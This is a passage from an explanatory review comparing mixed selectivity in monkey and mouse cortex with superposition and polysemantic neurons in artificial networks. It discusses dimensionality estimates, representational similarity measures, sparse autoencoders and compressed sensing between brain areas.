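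One nonlinear neuron is enough to solve it. In the table, the third neuron is active only for stimulus 2 in context 2, so its activity is S × C.

| Condition | C | S | S × C | 2(S × C) − S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1, context 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus 2, context 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stimulus 1, context 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stimulus 2, context 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three activities, and a threshold of −0.5 separates the wanted conditions from the others. The third neuron's activity moves one of the four patterns out of the plane, so the patterns now form a tetrahedron.

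The activity dimensionality of a population is the number of independent directions that its activity patterns span across a set of conditions. Measured around the average pattern, it is two for the square and three for the tetrahedron. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "respond" and "do not respond". A linear readout can perform all 16 on the tetrahedron but only 14 on the square, where it fails on XOR and its reverse. As the number of conditions grows, the classifications that need high dimensionality become the majority. The nonlinear neurons must also differ from each other, because a hundred copies of the third neuron would add no more dimensions than one copy.

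### 237 neurons and 24 conditions

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other and had to remember both objects and their order. In the recognition task, it then saw a second sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched the first. In the recall task, it then saw three objects together and had to look at the two earlier ones in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials.

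The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and there were two tasks, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Many neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One neuron responded mostly to A and D as second objects, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

Pure and linear mixed neurons could have produced at most 7 dimensions around the mean response. The first object contributes three, because four possible objects allow three independent differences from the mean. The second object also comes from a set of four and contributes three more, and the task contributes one. Counting the mean response as a dimension raises the limit to 8. Nonlinear neurons can produce up to 24 dimensions by the same count, one for each condition.

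Dimensionality is difficult to measure directly because noise makes patterns look more independent than they are. Rigotti and colleagues instead considered the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 24 conditions. They estimated how many of these classifications a linear readout could perform on trials it had not been trained on, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality.

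During the delay after the second object, the estimate reached the maximum of 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and similar noise, it stayed below 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 classifications. The logarithm only approximates the dimensionality, and for the square above it would give 3.8 instead of 3. An estimate at the maximum is more reliable, because a linear readout can perform every classification only if the patterns have the highest possible dimensionality.

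The number of neurons is a more serious limitation. The estimate grew with the size of the population, and for populations larger than 237, Rigotti and colleagues had to construct more neurons by resampling. They took a recorded neuron and exchanged the objects' labels, so that its responses to A, B, C and D became responses to B, D, A and C. Relabelling a purely selective neuron produces another purely selective neuron, so resampling cannot create nonlinear mixing where there was none. But it assumes that the cortex contains neurons with these exchanged preferences. The recordings also came from different sessions, so the population patterns combine responses that were not all recorded at the same time.

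A local code with one neuron for each condition would also have 24 dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out such a code because the activity was fairly dense and the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

### Information that no average reveals

Physiologists traditionally call a neuron selective for the task if its average activity differs between tasks. Rigotti and colleagues added noise to each neuron's activity until its average was the same across tasks, while preserving differences between individual conditions. They could still decode the task from the population's activity.

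For example, a neuron might fire strongly for object A in the recognition task and for object B in the recall task, and weakly in the other two cases. Its average firing rate is the same in both tasks, but the task can be identified by combining its activity with that of a second neuron that indicates which object the monkey saw. If every neuron has the same average in both tasks, any weighted sum of them does too, so no single linear readout can classify the task correctly in every condition. With 24 conditions, however, a linear readout could in principle classify all but one correctly.

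Early in the trial, the task could be decoded only at chance level, when there was little other information to combine with it. Accuracy improved as the monkey memorized more objects, and approached the accuracy for the original data. The same method also worked for decoding the identity of each object. Searching only for neurons with clear average preferences would therefore have missed much of the information in this population.

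### Errors and training

If the monkeys used the additional dimensions, dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials, and found lower dimensionality on those trials. The objects the monkey had seen could still be decoded from the neurons, so a loss of that information does not explain the drop. Neither do differences in average firing rate, variability or the number of trials. The result is still a correlation, and a lapse of attention, for instance, could cause both the error and the lower dimensionality.

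Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, found a weaker connection with behaviour. They compared prefrontal recordings from before and after monkeys learned to judge whether two successive stimuli matched. In the location task, training raised the share of nonlinear mixed neurons from 6.2% to 12.3% while the second stimulus was visible, and estimated dimensionality rose from 5.7 to 10.3. In the shape task, the share hardly changed (5.8% before and 6.7% after), and dimensionality stayed at 2.7. Nonlinear mixing of shape with match status was about as common in a harder task that required remembering both location and shape (4.4% of neurons) as in the shape task (4.1%).

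These last figures are no higher than chance. Dang and colleagues counted an interaction as significant at the 5% level, so about 5% of neurons would pass even if none mixed anything nonlinearly. The shape results therefore suggest that this population contained little nonlinear mixing of shape, which makes them a poor test of whether such mixing increases with difficulty.

Dang and colleagues also found no difference in nonlinear mixing between correct and error trials in the location task. They warned that they had few error trials and that even correct trials showed little nonlinear mixing when they compared equal numbers of each, so they could have missed a drop on error trials. Their study makes it unlikely that every working-memory task depends heavily on nonlinear mixing, but it doesn't refute the result of Rigotti and colleagues, whose monkeys had to remember an order and alternate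 between two tasks.

Other studies connect nonlinear mixing with learning and performance. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) compared trained mice with untrained mice that ran through the same maze, and concluded that mixed selectivity in the posterior cortex emerged through learning. In *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* (2024), nonlinear mixing of colour and orientation predicted accuracy on an XOR task, but only in one of two training groups.

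### Expansion and compression

The monkeys in Rigotti and colleagues' experiment had to keep track of three variables. Many neurons combined these variables in different ways, which increased the number of dimensions in the population's activity. Superposition does the reverse by fitting many features into fewer dimensions. In the artificial test of sparse autoencoders described earlier, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions. The monkey experiment had only 24 conditions for 237 neurons, so even if each condition had its own direction, all the directions could have been at right angles to one another. The recordings are therefore not evidence of superposition, but they don't rule it out, because the neurons presumably also represent many things that the experiment did not vary.

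The kind of mixing also differs. When a layer stores features in superposition, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of feature values, at least before any ReLU. This is linear mixed selectivity, which cannot raise dimensionality above the number of features. Superposition also depends on sparsity, whereas in the memory task every variable had a value on every trial once both objects had appeared.

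A closer match in artificial networks may be a layer that is wider than its input. Language models typically contain many such layers. GPT-2 Small, for example, expands 768-dimensional vectors into layers of 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768 dimensions. Tye and colleagues trace the principle to Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early neural network whose middle layer received random combinations of the inputs. This random mixing let a linear readout separate patterns that it could not separate in the original inputs.

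This comparison is based on the networks' design, and it has two limits. First, training adjusts the wide layer to particular tasks, and Tye and colleagues point out that a network trained for one task may need only a few specific mixtures, not a high-dimensional representation. Second, a layer of 3,072 neurons may represent far more than 3,072 features, in which case the layer itself uses superposition.

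Expansion and compression may serve different purposes in the same network. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the results. It would therefore be reasonable for a network to store features compactly and compute new ones in a wider layer, but the result does not show that trained language models do this.

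### The number of mixtures

Maximal dimensionality becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With V binary variables, there are 2^V conditions, and the population needs at least that many neurons to represent them with maximal dimensionality. For 20 variables, that is more than a million neurons.

Tye and colleagues argue that animals rarely need to mix every variable. If 20 variables are split evenly between two tasks, separate populations for the two tasks need only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons. They propose that rhythmic brain activity and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, determine which variables mix at a given moment. Sparse features can similarly reduce the number of neurons needed in superposition, because the code does not have to work for every combination of features.

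### Recovering separate stimuli

When neurons are noisy, mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, studied neurons whose response to several objects combines their responses to each. In their theoretical analysis, some common forms of mixing severely reduced a decoder's accuracy in recovering the individual objects, and the loss grew with the number of objects.

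Two neurons are enough to illustrate the problem. Let a and b be the strengths of two stimuli, and let the neurons' activities be

r₁ = 0.6a + 0.4b and r₂ = 0.4a + 0.6b.

Without noise, we can recover a exactly as 3r₁ − 2r₂. But if each neuron has independent noise of the same size, the noise in this estimate is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, times as large. The noise would not have grown if each neuron had responded to only one stimulus. It also doesn't grow in the rotated code described earlier, because the directions in that code stay at right angles. The two directions here overlap, so this code has the same geometrical problem as superposition even though it has as many neurons as stimuli.

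By contrast, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, found that nonlinear mixing can reduce decoding errors for the same number of spikes. Suppose a code uses two spikes to represent one of two stimuli in one of two contexts. A pure code uses one spike for the stimulus and one for the context, so changing the context moves only one spike to a different neuron. If each combination of stimulus and context has its own neuron, changing the context moves both spikes, and noise is less likely to confuse the combinations. The two results are compatible because Orhan and Ma studied how to separate several objects, whereas Johnston and colleagues studied how to identify a combination of features.

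### Flexibility and generalization

High dimensionality lets a readout treat every condition differently, but makes it harder for the readout to generalise to new conditions. Suppose a readout is trained to distinguish blue from green using only squares, and is then tested on diamonds. A change of colour moves the population's activity along a colour direction plus an interaction direction for squares, and along the colour direction minus the interaction direction for diamonds. If the two components are equally strong and at right angles, these two movements are also at right angles, and training on squares does not help with diamonds. If there is no interaction, the movements are identical and the readout transfers perfectly.

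In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied how the balance changes as animals learn. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the rule was an XOR. The animals only had to keep their eyes on the screen, and they increasingly looked away early when the combination was unrewarded. Recordings in the first experiment began on the first day of training and included 376 neurons.

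Early in learning, the neurons' preferences were consistent with random mixing, and a linear readout could decode colour, shape and the XOR. By the end, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the XOR had not. Two colours, two shapes and two widths of the shape gave eight conditions, though width was irrelevant to the reward. The researchers also measured average decoding accuracy over all 35 ways to divide these conditions into equal halves. This average fell too, so the activity had become lower-dimensional.

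A neuron selective only for the XOR of colour and shape still mixes them nonlinearly. But the activity of a population of such neurons has only one dimension, so counting nonlinear neurons does not measure how flexible the code is. As with the neuron for praise, one could also say that these neurons have pure selectivity for an expected reward.

The second experiment avoided this ambiguity by using activity recorded before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward would follow. Pink and khaki now had the same roles as blue and green. At first, neurons' preferences between the two old colours did not predict their preferences between the two new ones (the correlation was −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. The population had acquired what neuroscientists call an abstract geometry,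 in which a variable has the same direction whatever the details of the stimulus.

This seems to conflict with the maximal dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their macaques experienced one complete rule from the start, whereas the earlier monkeys had learned in stages and had to alternate between tasks. On this account, prefrontal activity keeps many dimensions while they may still be useful, and loses those that turn out to be irrelevant. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the training.

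### Are there distinct classes of neurons?

High-dimensional activity requires neurons with diverse responses, which limits how neatly they can be sorted into types. If a population has ten types and all neurons of a type respond identically, its activity has at most ten dimensions, however many neurons there are. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) accordingly treats mixed selectivity as a continuum without cell categories, in which the weight of each variable varies from neuron to neuron.

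Tye and colleagues report that neurons often seem to respond to random combinations of variables, but that some experiments have found groups with similar responses. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, therefore treat categorical mixing (with such groups) and category-free mixing (without them) as separate possibilities. Finding mixed selectivity doesn't show which is present, because neurons that combine several variables can still belong to recognizable groups. One neuron with a clear preference doesn't establish a specialized class either, since a population whose responses vary continuously will also contain some neurons that depend almost entirely on one variable.

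## Comparing brains and artificial networks

Some researchers now treat superposition as a general principle of neural coding. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) suggests that biological and artificial networks may succeed partly because they can compress many sparse features into fewer neurons. Klindt and colleagues developed the idea in more detail in a 2025 paper, later published in a journal as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). They set out three steps that lead from the activity of either kind of network to features that people can understand.

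### Additivity and three steps

Klindt and colleagues gave an image-recognition network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the network's activity patterns for the elephant and the ball closely resembled its pattern for the picture of both. The effect was statistically significant across ten further examples, but it did not hold for the pixels themselves.

Additivity alone does not show that a network has more features than neurons. A network with one neuron for "elephant" and another for "pink ball" would also be perfectly additive. Klindt and colleagues therefore also require that some feature directions overlap, but they can overlap even in a network with more neurons than features. Their claim about brains is therefore broader than the superposition hypothesis and easier to satisfy.

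The framework's first step is a theorem about networks that learn to sort inputs into categories. It assumes that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate the inputs, and that training finds the best possible solution. Under these assumptions, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, however complicated their relation to the inputs, so the network recovers the variables up to a linear mixing. But the proof requires as many neurons as variables, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with superposition.

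Brains meet these conditions poorly. Animals learn mostly without labelled categories. Similar theorems cover some kinds of learning without labels, but nobody knows whether a brain reaches the best solution to any one task. The prefrontal recordings of Rigotti and colleagues are a more direct problem, because the responses of many of those neurons were not weighted sums of the task variables. Counting each combination of object and task as a separate feature can restore linearity, but so much freedom in choosing features makes the claim of linearity hard to refute.

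The next step uses sparse coding to undo the mixing. This method assumes that few features are active at once, which is plausible for a brain because any scene contains only a small share of all possible objects. It also needs low-noise recordings from enough neurons.

The last step tests whether people can understand the recovered features. In one test, a person has to spot an intruder among several words that activate the same feature. "Elephant" is easy to find among "one", "two" and "three". But as Klindt and colleagues point out, the answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Brains add a further difficulty, because a monkey's features have to be useful to the monkey, and people may not be able to name them.

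Klindt and colleagues note that population codes are common in motor control but seem rarer in visual areas. They leave the reason for this difference open and do not claim that all brain areas use the same code.

### Identical features, low similarity

To compare two networks, researchers usually give them the same inputs and calculate how similar their activity is. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they measure how similarly each network responds to the two inputs in every pair, then correlate one network's values with the other's. The method works for brains as well as models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives how superposition affects the result.

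Suppose that the features vary independently and by equal amounts, and that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them. Let Gᵢⱼ be the overlap between the directions of features i and j in one network, and Hᵢⱼ the same overlap in the other. With many inputs, the RSA score approaches

Σ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ Hᵢⱼ²),

where the sums include the cases in which i and j are the same feature. Centered kernel alignment, another common measure, approaches the same value. The score therefore depends on how a network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

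For example, take two networks that each store the same four features in two neurons. The neurons of one network store f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄, and those of the other store f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄. ReLU readings recover all four features from both networks as long as only one feature is active at a time. But the score is only 0.5, because the numerator is 4 and each sum of squares is 8. Two networks with four neurons each and one feature per neuron, which share three features and differ in the fourth, score 0.75, so the pair that shares fewer features gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with random directions.

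If each network has m neurons and represents n features along random directions unrelated to the other's, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). With 3,200 features in 100 neurons, as in the earlier test of sparse autoencoders, that is about 0.03. But the expected score is only about 0.5 even with as many neurons as features, because random directions overlap in that case too, so a low score is not a measure of superposition. Liu and colleagues accept such scores, but only as a measure of how well a linear map relates the two sets of activity.

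In their simulations, sparse autoencoders restored most of the lost similarity wherever compressed sensing allows recovery. They then compared two real image models, DINO and CLIP. In most of the layers they tested, one model's sparse coefficients predicted the other model's activity better than its raw activity did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because they trained the autoencoders jointly, so each model's coefficients also had to reconstruct the other model's activity, which should improve the predictions whether or not the models use superposition.

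Liu and colleagues used no brain data. They note that brains might not fit the theory's assumption that two systems arrange their features in unrelated ways, because some kinds of neurons, from V1 cells to face-selective cells, respond very similarly across individuals and even species.

### Predicting brain activity from separated features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) included brain data in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, but they first trained pairs of toy networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet they mixed their shared features so differently that few neurons had a close counterpart in the other network. To score each pair's similarity, the researchers matched the neurons as well as possible and averaged the correlations. When they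 used the elements of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, the score rose for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for the pair with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common.

The results for image classifiers were also mixed. Separating the features in pairs of ResNet50 networks raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. In pairs of vision transformers, it raised the score in both layers tested. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have sparser features and so more superposition, while in the intermediate layer the autoencoder's errors may outweigh the benefit of separating them.

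The brain data were functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. The scanner measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Using sparse coefficients instead of the models' raw activity improved the prediction of responses in higher visual areas by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. These figures are for one participant, and the other three showed similar patterns.

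Longon and colleagues had too little voxel data to train a reliable autoencoder for the brain, so they separated features only in the artificial networks. The gain suggests that a model's features predict brain activity better than the model's neurons do, but not that the brain uses superposition, which they call uncertain. The gain could also have another cause. A sparse autoencoder applies a nonlinear function and produces more variables than it receives, and new nonlinear variables can make new predictions possible, as the extra neuron did in the XOR example. Longon and colleagues controlled for the number of variables with untrained autoencoders, but acknowledge that the trained ones may have built new representations instead of separating existing ones.

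Separating features does not always improve predictions of brain activity. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) modelled fMRI responses to spoken stories with sparse concept features, which only matched the accuracy of ordinary dense ones. However, the sparse features let them read from a voxel's weights which concepts it responded to, and separate overlapping maps of time, space and number. Klindt and colleagues describe a similar result from 2012. Sparse and dense word vectors predicted fMRI signals about equally well, but the sparse vectors raised precision on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%. Accuracy in predicting brain activity is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a sparse description is the right one.

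### A sparse autoencoder for a model of mouse cortex

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of individual neurons indirectly, through POYO+, an existing transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. POYO+ uses neural activity to predict what a mouse was seeing or how fast it was running. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 192 elements on a 64-dimensional layer near the model's output, then examined the elements using recordings made while mice watched moving stripes.

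Passing the layer's activity through the autoencoder reduced POYO+'s accuracy in identifying the direction of the stripes from about 45% to just over 40%. Guessing would achieve 12.5%. But the elements were more selective than the layer's original dimensions. The median element responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and temporal frequency (how quickly the stripes passed), compared with 90% for the median dimension.

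Freeman and colleagues set some of the elements to zero to check that they mattered. Zeroing those associated with SST neurons, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered the accuracy of identifying that type from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect the accuracy for VIP neurons, another inhibitory type. The loss was partial because some elements still carried information about both types. The elements associated with VIP neurons also showed stronger tuning to direction, consistent with earlier physiology.

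This is good evidence about how POYO+ makes its predictions but much weaker evidence about the mouse, because a transformer can combine neurons' activity in ways that the cortex does not. The evidence also does not show that the layer holds more than 64 features, since the researchers chose the number of elements in advance.

### Energy, noise and missing neurons

Energy use favors dedicated neurons over shared codes in brains, but not in most artificial networks. Spikes use energy, whereas a standard artificial network does the same arithmetic whether or not a neuron's activity is zero. If a feature has a value of 1, a dedicated neuron represents it with an activity of 1. If two neurons share the feature equally, as in the rotated code described earlier, each needs an activity of 0.71, or 1.41 in total. If energy use is proportional to activity, the shared code uses 41% more energy. If energy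 use grew with the square of activity, the two codes would use the same amount, but Elhage and colleagues note that experimental evidence seems to support energy use that grows in proportion to activity or more slowly.

Superposition would probably not be the best strategy for an artificial network that spends computation only on active neurons, because the network could give every feature a dedicated neuron without using more computation. A brain is somewhat closer to this case, but its neurons take up space and use energy even when silent.

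Noise in the brain could reduce superposition while making more neurons polysemantic. Separating overlapping directions amplifies the noise of individual neurons, as the example with two stimuli showed, so noisy spikes should favour less overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, comparably reduced a network's effective number of features, which was estimated from how evenly activity is spread over the elements of a sparse autoencoder. The paper also cites work showing that noise can make neurons polysemantic, because a network may store each feature redundantly in several neurons.

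Incomplete recordings can create the appearance of superposition. Researchers can read every neuron in a model, but physiologists usually record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area. For example, 1,000 neurons could represent 1,000 features in directions at right angles to one another, with every neuron contributing to every feature. In a recording of 100 of these neurons, each feature would still have a direction, but 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 100 dimensions. The features would therefore overlap in the recording, even though they do not overlap in the whole population.

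Interventions are also far easier in a model. Freeman and colleagues could remove an element by setting a number to zero, then run the same recordings through POYO+ again. In a living brain, an experimenter would have to shift the activity of many neurons at once, each by a specified amount, and could never repeat a trial exactly.

### Compression between brain areas

Even if energy and noise favour sparse codes within a brain area, the connections between areas may require compression. Elhage and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to fit along a small number of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) proposed an early version of this hypothesis. Only a fraction of the neurons in one area send axons to a given other area, so the receiving area lacks the full data that ordinary sparse coding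 needs. In this version, each area expands its incomplete input into a sparse code, computes with it and sends on a reduced version.

Compressed sensing explains how this could work. If an area represents 3,200 features, of which 20 are active at once, the earlier estimate suggests that a few hundred axons might be enough to carry them all. But the outgoing neurons would have to mix features, because with one feature each they could carry only a few hundred. The review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes related theoretical models in which a circuit stores sparse signals that have more entries than the circuit has neurons. These models show that the scheme is feasible, but they don't show that brains use it.

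A direct test would compare the neurons that project to another area with their neighbours that do not. If the hypothesis is right, the projecting neurons should respond to more unrelated features, and a larger share of them should be active at any one time. Sparse coding should recover the features from their activity more accurately than a linear readout, and the same features should reappear as sparse responses in the receiving area. If the projecting neurons were just as selective as their neighbours, that would count against the hypothesis for that pathway. Functional MRI cannot make this comparison because each voxel pools activity from both groups.

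The contrast might be small even if brain areas compress their messages. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and the networks used superposition when the features were sparse enough. A brain area could therefore compute with a partly compressed code without first expanding it fully.

### Polysemantic neurons in networks with spare capacity

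Neurons that respond to several features are easy to find in both brains and models, so they are a natural starting point for comparison. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as parallel concepts. But such neurons are weak evidence of superposition in either system, because they can also arise by chance or when features are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

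*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that a network's starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity. For example, suppose training assigns each of 100 features to whichever of 1,000 neurons happened to start with the strongest weight for it. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one, even though about 900 neurons have no feature. The chance that every feature gets its own neuron is below 1%.

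This network has ten times as many neurons as features, so it does not use superposition in the usual sense. It does under Klindt and colleagues' definition, because two features that share a neuron have overlapping directions. Features might also share neurons by chance in a brain, to the extent that its early connections are random, and finding such chance overlap would be weak evidence that the brain is short of neurons.

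A neuron can also look polysemantic because researchers have chosen the wrong features, as with the neuron that responds to praise. In a language model, a neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared word forms accounted for most of the overlap that standard measures would attribute to superposition, and that only a small remainder was genuine.

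Bereska and colleagues counted features instead of polysemantic neurons. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more effective features than neurons, probably because the inputs were not sparse. But their method depends on a sparse autoencoder finding the right features, and applying the method to a brain area would also require recordings from most of the area's neurons.
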